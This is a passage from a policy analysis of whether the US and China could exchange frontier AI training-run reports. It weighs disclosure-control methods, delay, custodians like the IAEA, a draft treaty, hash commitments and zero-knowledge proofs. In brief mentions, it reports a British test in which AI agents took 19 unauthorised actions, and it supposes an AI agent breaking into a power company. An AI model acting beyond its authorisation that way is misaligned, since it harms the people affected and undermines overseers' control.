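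The historical evidence is weaker. To argue that China would cheat, Dodge and Hochberg cite German rearmament between the wars, Soviet violations of arms treaties and China's conduct under trade agreements. None of these shows how China behaves in an agreement that requires it to report figures. In the supercomputer and plutonium cases, China openly stopped reporting, and there is no public evidence that it had submitted false numbers. A missing report is easier for a rival to deal with than a false one, because the rival knows at once that something has changed.

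Dodge and Hochberg also claim that nobody can inspect AI. They point out that the same model can draft a legal document and then a phishing campaign with no visible change in the equipment. That is a serious problem for rules about how people use a model, but much less of one for limits on the size of training runs. Dodge and Hochberg include chip-hours among the things inspectors could not check, but don't explain why. They say the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the article that makes this claim.

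Washington has treated the models themselves as strategic goods. Dodge and Hochberg add in the journal version of their article that Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June demanding that it treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and that the company then temporarily withdrew them from public release. Officials who had just restricted access to a model would probably be reluctant to tell Beijing how much computing power was used to train it.

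Other American experts think the danger is smaller. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* encourages companies to publish more about how training compute, data, model design and capability are related. It argues that publishing industry-wide figures would be unlikely to change the balance between the two countries, because most leading labs in both probably already understand them. This argument is reasonable for industry-wide trends but applies less well to one lab's runs, as the surprise at Anthropic's December disclosure showed.

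### Accusations of copying

The dispute over distillation has made the distrust worse. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, Lim and Kok reported. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about them. China called the accusation groundless. Over the summer Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xiao, and China's Commerce Ministry had accused Washington of double standards.

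If the accusation is true, Chinese labs are willing to take what they can from American ones, but that does not mean training-run reports would help them do it. Distillation requires a model's answers, often in very large numbers, and a report contains none. At most, a lab could learn from a report which upcoming model was worth copying.

Reports could be more awkward for China. Suppose a Chinese lab reports a run of 0.2×10^26 FLOP and then releases a model as capable as the specimen lab's, which took 1.1×10^26 FLOP. Washington could present the gap as evidence of distillation. The lab might simply have better methods, but proving that would require it to reveal far more than the report did. The customer field would also link the run to a company that American officials had already threatened with sanctions. Beijing therefore has the same reason to avoid these reports as its supercomputing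 centres had to avoid the TOP500.

### An offer to share bad news

On 20 September, twelve days after the accusation, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. He said such incidents could threaten national security, but did not explain how the system would work. Despite the distrust and Bessent's recent talk of sanctions, Washington had offered to share at least one kind of information.

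American and Chinese security experts had explained the danger in more detail a few days earlier in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). They warned that if an AI system interfered with the computers that control nuclear weapons, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. A quick message that the cause was an accident could prevent a war. Training-run reports would seldom be so urgent, and governments find it harder to accept a disadvantage now for a benefit that may come years later.

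An incident notice could contain more sensitive information than a training-run report. If an American lab's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, for example, a useful warning might have to identify the model and the weakness it exploited. Washington would presumably accept this because, unlike with a routine report, it could choose the wording and would send a notice only when silence was more dangerous.

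### Filing with Brussels

The EU's AI Act already requires American labs to report training compute to a foreign authority. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or expecting to meet it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the duty can apply before training ends, because companies plan their computing in advance. The specimen run would pass the threshold after about eight days, but the lab would know this beforehand, so the Commission could learn of the run before it started.

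Companies must also keep technical documentation, including the computing used and the length of the training, and provide it if the Commission asks. The European Commission (2025) devotes an annex of its guidelines to training compute, so companies in different countries should be counting roughly the same things. Of the specimen's six fields, the law clearly covers the amount of computing, the length of the run and the name of the lab. It does not focus on which data centre ran the training, the field that would be most useful to a saboteur.

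The Commission's AI Office receives the information. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and commission independent evaluations, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, so outside experts may see some of what a company provides. According to Dataconomy's summary, Article 78 of the Act requires officials to justify their requests legally, handle the data securely and protect trade secrets. These rules don't stop foreign spies, and a Chinese intelligence service might find Brussels an easier target than an American lab.

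OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties in 2025, while Meta refused. Washington's main public objection was to the burden on American companies. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and criticised foreign governments for tightening their rules on American technology firms. He did not argue that training-compute figures should be kept secret from Europeans.

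The labs' cooperation is evidence that they will accept a foreign government knowing these numbers, at least if it is friendly and can offer them something in return. A company that refuses could lose access to the European market. Beijing has no such leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't offer their models in China. Europe also has few labs that could exploit the figures, whereas China has several.

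The same law applies to Chinese labs that offer large enough models in the EU. Brussels may therefore collect training-compute figures from both countries even if Washington and Beijing have not agreed to exchange anything.

### What experts on both sides accept

Chinese and American researchers have gone further together than their governments. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organises international discussions of AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve researchers, several of them Chinese. The researchers agree that verification could make both countries more confident that the other was keeping its commitments. They think governments can turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check, using a combination of oversight, technical proof and features of the computing infrastructure.

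The emphasis on checkable claims matters for training-run reports because a government checking that no lab exceeded a limit needs convincing evidence of that one fact and may not need to know how much computing each lab used. The paper does not present any arrangement as ready to use. The methods vary in maturity, and Shih and colleagues want the two countries to develop them through research that both can trust. They are independent experts, so their agreement doesn't commit either government.

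Chinese experts writing in a personal capacity mostly focus on less sensitive subjects. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, proposes that the governments compare their methods for evaluating models, classify risks and report incidents, starting with emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Xiao does not propose sharing computing figures. Xiao also asks both sides to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting and to ensure that researchers can take part without risking their future travel. Researchers worried about their ability to travel are unlikely to volunteer details about training runs.

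Xiao's colleague Dong (2026) asks for more than assurances in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. The paper begins with a British test in which agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unauthorised actions. The demand for proof is therefore not only American. Beijing may want evidence about American models as much as Washington wants evidence about Chinese ones, which would give the two sides something to trade.

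The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends using the official dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This is similar to Daley's plan for joint testing.

### Refusing an exchange or refusing a field

A government refuses an exchange in principle if no change to the reports would make it accept. Dodge and Hochberg hold such a position, since removing the site field or delaying the reports would not help if China is certain to cheat. Beijing could also refuse in principle if the reports were part of an agreement that kept it behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any slowdown that would leave it permanently in second place, and thinks Washington would have to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal. But Beijing would then be objecting to the limits on AI development, and might accept the same reports without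 those limits.

In most of the cases described above, the governments seem to object to particular kinds of information. China told the TOP500 where LineShine is and how fast it runs, but withheld the name of the chip's maker. American labs tell Brussels how much computing they use, and Washington would tell Beijing about accidents. The table applies this evidence to the six fields. Its entries are guesses, since neither government has commented on a list like this.

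| Field | China's likely position | America's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Refuse, because names can lead to sanctions | Accept for commercial labs, refuse for military and intelligence users |
| Chips | Accept for Chinese chips, refuse for restricted American ones | Accept for large sites whose size is already roughly known |
| Amount of computing | Hesitate, because a low figure could prompt accusations of distillation | Resist, because the figure could show how efficient the labs are |
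| Dates | Accept advance notice, as for missile launches | Accept approximate dates, resist exact ones |
| Site | Refuse for military sites and those with restricted chips | Accept for well-known commercial sites, refuse for secret ones |
| Stated purpose | Accept a general description | Accept a general description |

If these guesses are right, the easiest report to agree on would be a short notice that a large training run was about to start, giving its approximate date and general purpose. For the specimen, it might say only that a lab in the country would begin training a general-purpose model in January. The rival would get some warning but learn almost nothing about the lab's methods. It also couldn't check the notice, because an inspector would need to know at least where the run was taking place and how many chips it used.

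## Whether aggregated or delayed reports would reduce the exposure

Governments could also keep the figures in a report but make them harder for a rival to use, either by adding several labs' figures together (aggregation) or by handing them over late. Statistical offices have done both for decades because companies that fill in business surveys have a similar worry about competitors. Aggregation works best when many companies of similar size contribute to a total, but frontier AI has only a few companies, some much larger than others.

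### Totals with few contributors

The standard European manual on this problem, the CoE on SDC's *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025), recommends a test called the p% rule in its chapter on totals, *Magnitude tabular data*. A statistical office subtracts the two largest contributions from a total. If the remainder is less than p per cent of the largest contribution, the total is unsafe to publish. Each office chooses its own value for p.

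The rule guards against the second-largest contributor, which can subtract its own figure from the total to get an upper limit on the largest contributor's figure. This limit is too high by the combined amount the smaller contributors reported, so it is a close estimate if they reported little.

Suppose five labs in one country report how much computing they used for training, and the total is 100 units. The table applies the rule to two ways of dividing the total, with p set at 15.

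| Labs' contributions | Left without the two largest | 15 per cent of the largest | Result | Second lab's estimate of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 10, 6, 4 | 20 | 7.5 | Pass | 70 (40 per cent too high) |
| 70, 20, 5, 3, 2 | 10 | 10.5 | Fail | 80 (14 per cent too high) |

A combined total of the American labs' chips would easily pass the rule. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, removing OpenAI and Google DeepMind from its list of five labs leaves 2.81 million H100-equivalents, more than ten times the 0.26 million the rule would require. Large training runs are less evenly spread among labs. If only two labs do a run big enough to report in a quarter, nothing remains after removing them, so the total fails however large the runs are. Statistical offices normally require at least three contributors for this reason.

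The office must also apply the test to labs, even though compute providers file the reports. Suppose five providers each report 20 units, with four hosting the same lab and the fifth hosting another. The total seems very safe if the office looks only at providers, but it fails the test because the labs' contributions are 80 and 20. The handbook chapter warns of a similar mistake with companies that have branches in several regions.

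A rival government can subtract outside estimates from the other country's total, though it has no figure of its own to subtract. In the passing case, if its analysts know the size of each of the four smaller labs to within 20 per cent, they can put those labs' combined size at 40 to 60 units, which leaves 40 to 60 for the largest. If they had previously put the largest lab at 35 to 70, the total narrows their range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.5. If their estimates of the smaller labs were accurate to within 15 per cent, they would also know the largest lab's size to within 15 per cent, which is the accuracy the rule was supposed to prevent.

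The second-largest lab could manage with much less accurate estimates. A stricter version of the test, the (p,q) rule, assumes that this lab already knows the combined size of the smaller labs to within q per cent. The total that passed the original test becomes unsafe if q is below 37.5, because 37.5 per cent of the smaller labs' 20 units is 7.5 units, or 15 per cent of the largest lab's 50. Public estimates may already be that accurate for a group of labs, since the errors for individual labs partly cancel out.

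Competitors at home could therefore learn as much from a published total as a foreign government could. Heim and Egan proposed collecting totals of cloud computing by region every six months, but suggested that the information flow only from companies to the government, partly to avoid antitrust problems. An exchange would also send the totals to a foreign government, which might share them with its own labs.

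Labs can also expose each other by publishing their own figures. The handbook chapter describes a hypothetical total covering 100 companies, 99 of which must publish their figures because they are on the stock market. Anyone can subtract those 99 figures from the total to find the last company's. Similarly, if four of the five labs disclosed their training compute, anyone with the total could calculate the fifth lab's. Anthropic wants the public to be able to track how frontier labs allocate their computing, and as more labs publish such figures, a total will conceal less about the remaining labs.

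When a total fails the test, a statistical office usually withholds it. According to the handbook chapter, offices must keep the value of p secret, but two governments would have to negotiate it, so both would know it. If p were 15, the rival could infer from a withheld total that one lab did more than 46 per cent of the country's reported training. The total would have to be less than 2.15 times the largest contribution, because the second-largest lab can at most equal the largest and the others together add less than 15 per cent of the largest contribution. METR had a similar problem with its assessment of Anthropic, because some redactions were "challenging to describe clearly without revealing sensitive information".

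### Subtraction and sudden jumps

A combined total for the United States and China would let each country calculate the other's figure by subtracting its own. If the total is 100 units and the United States knows that its own labs used 70, it can work out that China's used 30. The total would hide only how each country's computing is divided among its labs.

Adding other countries to the total would help only if they did a lot of training. If they contributed 2 units on top of the 100, China could estimate the American figure to within 3 per cent. They would need to contribute at least 10.5 units for the total to pass at p = 15.

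Subtracting overlapping totals can also expose individual figures. The British Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) gives the example of two tables, one covering people aged 15 to 19 and the other people aged 15 to 18. The difference between them is the figure for 19-year-olds. Something similar could happen if Brussels published a total for all runs above 10^25 FLOP and a US-China agreement produced one for runs above 10^26. If only one lab had done a run between those sizes, subtracting would reveal it. Training-run reports would lack the partial protection that household surveys get from small samples and weighted answers, since the reports are supposed to cover every large run.

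A rival could also estimate a run's size by subtracting one quarter's total from the next. Suppose a country reports 200 million chip-hours of large training runs in one quarter and 243.2 million in the next, when the specimen run is added. If the other runs' total normally changes by up to 10 million from quarter to quarter, the rival can put the new run at 33 to 53 million chip-hours. A run ten times as large would raise the total to 632 million, and the rival could estimate its size to within about 2 per cent. Quarterly totals therefore protect the biggest runs least, and those runs matter most to an agreement. If satellite images showed that only one lab had recently opened a large enough campus, the rival could guess whose run it was.

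Yearly totals would protect the specimen run better, because they would combine it with 800 million chip-hours of other training. A normal 5 per cent change in that other training would be almost as large as the run. But the monitor would have to wait up to a year for the total.

### Rounding, bands and noise

A government that does not want to rely on totals can make each figure less precise. Suppose an agreement limits every training run to 10^27 FLOP and requires reports on runs above 10^25. The table compares three ways to blur the specimen run's figure of 1.1×10^26 FLOP. The noise in the last row is a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 per cent.

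| Method | What the report gives for the specimen | What the rival can conclude | Cost to the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest 10^26 | 1×10^26 FLOP | 0.5 to 1.5×10^26 | Misses runs up to 5 per cent over the limit |
| Tenfold bands | Between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP | 1 to 3×10^26, using its earlier guess of 0.5 to 3 | None, if the limit is at the edge of a band |
| 30 per cent noise | Usually 0.8 to 1.4×10^26 FLOP | Roughly 0.8 to 1.4×10^26 | Misses some violations and raises false alarms |

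Rounding protects small runs much better than large ones. If a run were reported as 9×10^26 FLOP, the rival would know its size to within about 6 per cent.

Bands hide large and small runs equally well in proportion to their size. Their big advantage is that the monitor can still tell whether a lab kept to the limit. But the bands have to move with the limit. If the governments lowered it to 5×10^26 FLOP, a report of "between 10^26 and 10^27" would no longer show whether a run was legal. They would have to add an edge at 5×10^26, and every additional edge gives the rival more information. A series of reports would also show when a lab's runs moved up a band.

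Adding random errors to reported figures leaves numbers that analysts can add up and compare, but the protection weakens each time a report repeats a figure that does not change, such as the number of chips at a site. By averaging nine reports with independent errors, a rival could reduce the typical error from 30 to 10 per cent. A government could prevent this by using the same random error every time, but then one leaked true figure would let the rival correct all the reports.

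Noise also makes it harder for the monitor to tell whether a run is legal. A run 20 per cent over the limit would appear legal about 29 per cent of the time, while a legal run of 9×10^26 FLOP would appear to break the limit about 36 per cent of the time. Two governments that already distrust each other would struggle with so many false alarms. To clear up each one, the reporting country would probably have to show the exact figure, and perhaps admit inspectors, so it could end up revealing more than if it had added no noise.

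Bands, then, seem clearly the best of these methods for a limit on individual runs. But somebody still has to see the exact figure to confirm that a lab has put its run in the right band.

### How the IMF keeps countries' reserves secret

China already takes part in one international exchange that relies on aggregation. Many central banks keep secret the mix of dollars, euros and other currencies in their reserves, because revealing it could move markets or cause political trouble. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) still collects this information every quarter from 149 countries and other holders of reserves. It publishes only world totals, about three months after the date they describe (Kwende and Nephew, 2025, *Improving the Analytical Usefulness of the IMF's COFER Data*). Only four IMF staff can see the figures for individual countries. Everyone else at the IMF gets the same kind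 of high-level totals as the public, according to the IMF's *Reserve-Related Initiatives* (2016).

The IMF used to publish separate totals for advanced and emerging economies. In September 2015 it published its first list of participants, naming the 96 that had agreed to be named, and stopped publishing the separate totals. According to the IMF's *Update on Reserve-Related Initiatives* (2015), it did so because readers who knew which countries were in each group might have been able to work out individual figures. A training-run exchange would face a similar choice between naming the labs it covers and breaking down their total.

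China was the hardest country to add, because it held nearly 30 per cent of the world's reserves. An example with invented numbers shows how the totals could reveal a newcomer's holdings. Suppose the countries already reporting hold $6 trillion in reserves, including $3.72 trillion (62 per cent) in dollars. If a country with $3 trillion joins and the dollar total rises to $5.46 trillion, anyone can subtract to find that the newcomer holds $1.74 trillion in dollars, or 58 per cent of its reserves.

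To avoid this, the IMF agreed to let China report its reserves gradually. In *Transcript of a Conference Call on the SDR Basket* (2016), IMF official Siddharth Tiwari said China had begun with a "representative portfolio on a partial basis" and would reach full coverage within two or three years. In *Has the dollar lost ground as the dominant international currency?* (2019), former IMF economist Prasad doubts that the early portions were representative, because one representative portion would have roughly revealed the currency mix of the whole. He thinks China had good reasons to report its dollars first.

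The arrangement still revealed that a country with large reserves was joining. IMF (2017) figures show that reserves whose currency the IMF did not know fell from $4.1 trillion at the end of 2015 to $2.9 trillion a year later, and few countries could have caused such a drop.

The currency mix stayed secret for longer, despite at least one serious attempt to work it out. China publishes the value of its reserves in dollars and, separately, what its central bank paid for foreign currency in yuan. How the gap between the two changes with exchange rates depends on which currencies China holds. In *The US$3trn question* (2016), the Chinese investment bank CICC used this to estimate that dollars made up about 66.7 per cent of the reserves. China later disclosed that the share had been 58 per cent at the end of 2015, about half a year before CICC published its estimate. An intelligence service might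 have done better, but an error of almost nine percentage points suggests that the secrecy worked reasonably well.

Gradual reporting made the published figures less reliable. The dollar's share of known reserves rose from about 62 per cent to 66 per cent in early 2015, then fell back to 62 per cent by 2018. Journalists took the fall as a sign that the dollar was losing its dominance, but Prasad thinks it was probably an artefact of how China and other countries had joined. Kwende and Nephew accept that adding large countries to the totals gradually could hide real trends or create false ones. If a secretariat did the same with training-run totals, the monitor could mistake a change in reporting for a crash programme.

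The IMF adopted a better method in December 2025, when it began estimating the reserves of countries that don't report, mostly from the average mix of similar countries that do. When one of them joins, its real figures replace the estimate, so the total changes only by the estimate's error. Suppose a secretariat had estimated a missing lab at 40 units and the lab then reported 45. The total would rise by 5 units instead of 45, and the rival would have much more trouble working out the lab's size. Such estimates help people who study trends, but a monitor can't use them to verify that a lab obeyed a limit.

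China also had a reason to join. In October 2016 the IMF added China's currency to the basket that sets the value of the IMF's reserve asset, and Tiwari listed the new reporting among the preparations for that change. A US-China exchange would have to offer Beijing a comparable incentive. Aggregation would also give much less protection, because the totals would combine a handful of labs rather than 149 participants. In addition, no one uses the IMF's totals to catch a country breaking a promise.

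### How quickly a report ages

China also used delay to protect its reserve figures. It first published the dollar's share in July 2019, but only for the end of 2014, according to Xinhua's *China reveals return, structure of forex reserves for 1st time* (2019). The next year's report gave only the share for the end of 2015, as Zhou reported in the South China Morning Post. The share had fallen by about one percentage point a year, from 79 per cent in 1995 to 58 per cent in 2014, so even a figure more than four years old was a fair guide to the current share.

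Figures on frontier AI go out of date much faster. If effective compute at the frontier grows G-fold a year, a frontier run reported d years ago is now behind by a factor of G^d. Training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year and the efficiency of methods about sixfold, so G is about 30. After three months, the run is behind by a factor of 30^0.25, or about 2.3.

| Growth in effective compute per year | 3 months old | 6 months old | 12 months old |
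|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold (better methods, no larger runs) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 30-fold (better methods and larger runs) | 2.3 | 5.5 | 30 |
| 900-fold (the 30-fold pace doubled) | 5.5 | 30 | 900 |

The top row may suit a lab like Anthropic, most of whose 2026 models took fairly little compute to train. The bottom row is an extreme case that assumes the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic applies to effective compute across the whole frontier, which METR did not show. At that pace, a three-month-old report would be as out of date as a six-month-old one is at the 30-fold pace.

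These factors exaggerate the protection in two ways. First, a rival has to wait for a model's release before it can compare the model's capability with the computing used to train it. If the specimen's lab releases its model four months after training, a report that arrives in the month of release does not slow the rival down, so only delay after release protects information about the lab's efficiency. A year's delay after release would make a real difference, because the rival's own methods would improve about sixfold in that time, more than the 5.5-fold advantage the report would reveal.

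A rival can also project old figures forward. Suppose reports arrive a year late, the latest gives a country's largest run as 10^27 FLOP, and the rival expects growth of between fourfold and sixfold a year. The rival would estimate today's largest run at 4 to 6×10^27 FLOP, a narrower range than outsiders have for most labs' current computing. The projection would fail if the labs had changed course, as Anthropic's small runs showed. Delay therefore hides a change of direction much better than it hides steady growth.

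British guidance warns that recent business data in particular may be valuable to competitors. For a training run, recency matters most for information about timing. After a few months, a rival no longer needs to know that a run is in progress, and a forecast of the model's release date is no longer useful once the lab has released it.

Other information stays useful for years. A data centre stays in the same place, so someone planning sabotage could use a year-old address. Officials could still impose sanctions over last year's rental, and the customer may well still be using the same provider. A lab's habits, such as how long it usually waits between training and release, probably change slowly. Delay protects the customer and site fields least, and these are among the most dangerous to disclose.

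### What delay does to the warning

A monitor also needs to know when runs take place, and delay makes that information useless to it as well. If the specimen run lasts from 1 January to 31 March, a report delayed by three months arrives at the end of June, and one delayed by six months arrives at the end of September. The model exists by either date, and by September the lab may have released it. Daley wants monitoring to continue during training, with a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious run. Penalties would start with extra inspections or the loss of market access. These measures could not stop a run that had ended months before the report arrived.

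Late evidence could still deter cheating if the eventual punishment were severe enough. In the earlier numerical example, the cheat gained 4 units if nobody noticed the secret run and lost 6 if the rival detected it, so a 40 per cent chance of detection removed the expected gain. That assumed the rival found out in time to stop the cheat from benefiting. If the rival finds out a year late, the cheat gains 4 units before losing 6, a net loss of only 2. The expected gain from cheating is then 4(1 − p) − 2p, where p is the chance of detection, and it falls to zero when p reaches 67 per cent.

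The rival's satellites and spies provided a 20 per cent chance, so reports and inspections would have to add 47 points instead of 20. At the original 2 units of information for every 10 points, they would give the rival information worth 9.3 units if it broke the agreement, while keeping the agreement is worth only 5. An agreement would be possible only if the delay cut the value of the information almost in half, to 1.1 units for every 10 points. That might be achievable for dates and current runs but looks very difficult for sites and customers.

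Governments chose to give early notice of missile launches, with little detail. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. A notice that arrived after the launch would have been too late to prevent a false alarm.

Governments could divide a training-run report in the same way, publishing a short notice before the run and the details much later. In December, the specimen's government might announce a run of between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP starting in January. The chip-hours would appear only in a yearly total, more than a year after that notice. The rival could still estimate the release date. If runs last two to four months and release follows three to six months later, it could expect the model between June and November. With the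 exact end date, it could narrow that to July to September.

The monitor would get its warning, and the band would show whether the planned run was within the limit. Checking the lab's report would still require more information, such as the site and the number of chips. The table compares how aggregation and delay would affect each field.

| Field | Aggregation | Delay of a year | Cost to the monitor |
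|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Hides names if several labs of similar size contribute | Helps little, because labs may keep the same provider | Totals cannot show that two small runs belong to one lab |
| Chips | Hides ordinary clusters, but a very large new one causes a jump | Helps somewhat, because labs keep adding chips | Totals are hard to compare with satellite pictures of one site |
| Amount of computing | Totals hide small runs, and bands also hide the exact size of large ones | Hides current runs, but the rival can project the trend | Totals cannot show that each run was within a limit, but bands can |
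| Dates | Quarterly or yearly periods hide the exact days | Removes nearly all their value for forecasting a release | Delay removes the warning |
| Site | Regional totals hide addresses if a region has several large sites | Helps very little, because buildings stay where they are | Inspectors do not know where to go |
| Stated purpose | Little to hide in a general description | Little to hide | Delay removes early notice of an unusual project |

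## Giving the reports to a third party, or proving compliance without them

A blurred or late report still reaches the rival. To keep the figures from the rival, a government could give them to a custodian, a third party that passes on only what both sides have agreed to share. Or the government could keep the figures at home and send a compliance answer, which states only that a lab followed a rule and includes enough proof for the rival to believe it.

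### How two international bodies keep secrets

The IAEA is probably the best-known custodian. About 182 countries had safeguards agreements with it in 2024, according to UN Geneva (2025). Under the standard agreement, a country declares its nuclear material and facilities to the agency. Only staff who need the details for their work may see them, and the agency's board of member governments may receive them only as far as its duties require. Publishing even summary figures takes the board's approval and the consent of the countries concerned. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes the agency's duty to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and adds that staff face criminal penalties for leaks.

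A country can also keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors read it without taking a copy. An AI lab might accept the same arrangement for its training records.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has more detailed rules on secrecy. It classifies information as restricted, protected or highly protected, and the country that submits the information proposes the level. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and a special commission handles disputes over leaks. But the OPCW routinely gives each country's declarations to the other members, who must protect them at the same level. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments are meant to judge for themselves whether the others comply.

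If an American lab filed the specimen report under IAEA-style rules, Beijing would normally see only the custodian's conclusion. Under OPCW-style rules, Beijing would get all six fields, marked "highly protected".

Either kind of custodian also stores many secrets in one place, so one spy could copy every past report. Suppose each employee with access has a 1 per cent chance each year of starting to spy for the rival. With 20 such employees, the chance that at least one does so is 18 per cent a year. With four, the number of people at the IMF who can see countries' reserve figures, it is about 4 per cent a year and 33 per cent over ten years.

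A custodian between just two countries would also be unusual. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counted 61 ways of checking compliance in two-country arms agreements, and in 58 of them the parties checked each other directly. Separate bodies were common only in agreements among many countries, where they did the checking in nearly half the cases.

### Iran's accusation against the IAEA

A custodian can lose a member's trust even if nobody proves that it leaked anything. According to TASS, the Iranian news agency Fars alleged in June 2025 that the IAEA had passed Tehran's confidential letters to Israel, citing a source in Iranian intelligence. Fars also alleged that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. The source said the evidence came from a secret archive of Israeli documents that Iran had obtained.

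The documents Iran published don't establish this. One appears to be a planning memo for a panel discussion at an American university, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) describes another as an Israeli request to meet Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general. The Jerusalem Post identified some of the material as public records of Grossi's visits. All three outlets are Israeli, but a meeting request would be weak evidence no matter who reported it.

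Before Fars published its report, Grossi had said the agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's confidential documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). If so, the agency failed to keep its files from a country it was inspecting, though this neither supports nor refutes Iran's charge. Grossi added that the Israeli material Iran claimed to have seized "seems to refer" to Soreq, an Israeli research centre that the agency monitors, according to The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*. So Iran may well have obtained genuine Israeli documents, but it has published nothing that shows the agency giving Iranian secrets to Israel.

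Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated the accusation in November 2026, as Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reported in English. Later that month Iran's Foreign Ministry complained separately that IAEA reports repeatedly reach Western media before their official release. By then the agency had been unable to verify Iran's nuclear programme for more than a year, as Grossi told its board in September.

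Iran's suspicion has some basis. Scher and colleagues point out that governments give the IAEA satellite images and other intelligence about countries it inspects, and an inspected country may assume that the IAEA passes information back to them. In Iraq, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams. A secretariat for AI would face the same suspicion. If Beijing learned that the specimen run used 20,000 chips, Washington might blame the secretariat, although the figure could equally have come from satellites or a spy at the compute provider. The secretariat would have no good way to rebut the accusation without a record of who had opened the report.

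### A draft treaty that filters nothing

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require advance approval for those above 10^22 FLOP. A Coalition Technical Body would collect the information. The table shows who would see it.

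| Information | Technical body | American and Chinese governments |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Location, chip type, number and serial numbers, updated every 90 days | The same |
| Planned runs above 10^22 FLOP | An estimate of the FLOP, and supervised access to all code and training data | Information about the run, and inspectors on site who must approve it |
| Approved runs | Copies of the model on request, including the finished one | Whatever the body receives |
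| Interviews with AI researchers | Results of the interviews | Reports that leave out secrets where possible |

Other countries would see sensitive information mainly if the two governments invited them to a discussion that needed it. But the body "does not filter or withhold information" from Washington or Beijing, so it would protect secrets from everyone except the two governments most likely to exploit them. Scher and colleagues think both powers will insist on doing their own analysis, and they list the risk of leaking sensitive information among the plan's drawbacks.

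Some clauses limit this openness. Inspectors are not allowed to remove data from a training site and should pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, so it is unclear how much of a lab's code would reach the rival government. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors.

The specimen run would be illegal under this treaty. At 35 per cent utilisation, it would pass the approval threshold after 12 minutes and the threshold for the ban after 20 hours. The ban would make some secrets less valuable, because a rival that learned a better training method could not legally use it in a large run. If the treaty collapsed, though, each government would know where the other's chips were and might know a good deal about the other's methods.

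### Sealed declarations

A government that trusts no custodian can keep the report itself and still stop anyone from rewriting it later without being detected. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one digit gives a completely different one. With a good modern hash, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or to make a second file that matches it.

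For the specimen report, the procedure would go like this:

1. The lab fills in the six fields in an agreed format and adds a long random number.
2. It calculates the fingerprint of the whole file, signs it and publishes it on 1 January, the day the run starts.
3. It stores the file and the random number. The rival has only the fingerprint.
4. If the rival later has grounds for a challenge, the lab hands over the file. The rival calculates the fingerprint again and checks that it matches the published one.

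The random number is essential because without it, a computer could try every possible report. With 12 labs, 1,000 plausible chip counts, 365 start dates, 180 run lengths and 100 sites, there are about 79 billion combinations. A computer that tests a billion fingerprints a second would try them all in about 79 seconds. A long enough random number makes such a search infeasible.

The lab can also seal each field separately, with its own random number. If satellite pictures made the rival doubt the location, the lab could open the site field and leave the chip-hours sealed. Sealing also helps when a government releases a report a year late. The rival would normally have to trust that nobody edited the report in the meantime, but a fingerprint from the start of the run lets the rival check.

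A seal locks in a report's contents but doesn't make them true. A lab could seal a false chip count as easily as a real one, so the rival would need other evidence to compare with the opened report. Publishing one fingerprint for each run also reveals how many runs there are and when they start. A lab could avoid this by publishing one fingerprint every Monday, covering either that week's new runs or an empty file of the same format.

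### Proving that a run stayed under a limit

Opening a sealed report still reveals it. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing the other side that a claim is true without revealing anything else, as *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains. In a common illustration, a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball that otherwise look identical. A friend wants to prove that the colours differ without revealing which ball is which. The colour-blind person hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would have a one-in-two chance of being right in each round and about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

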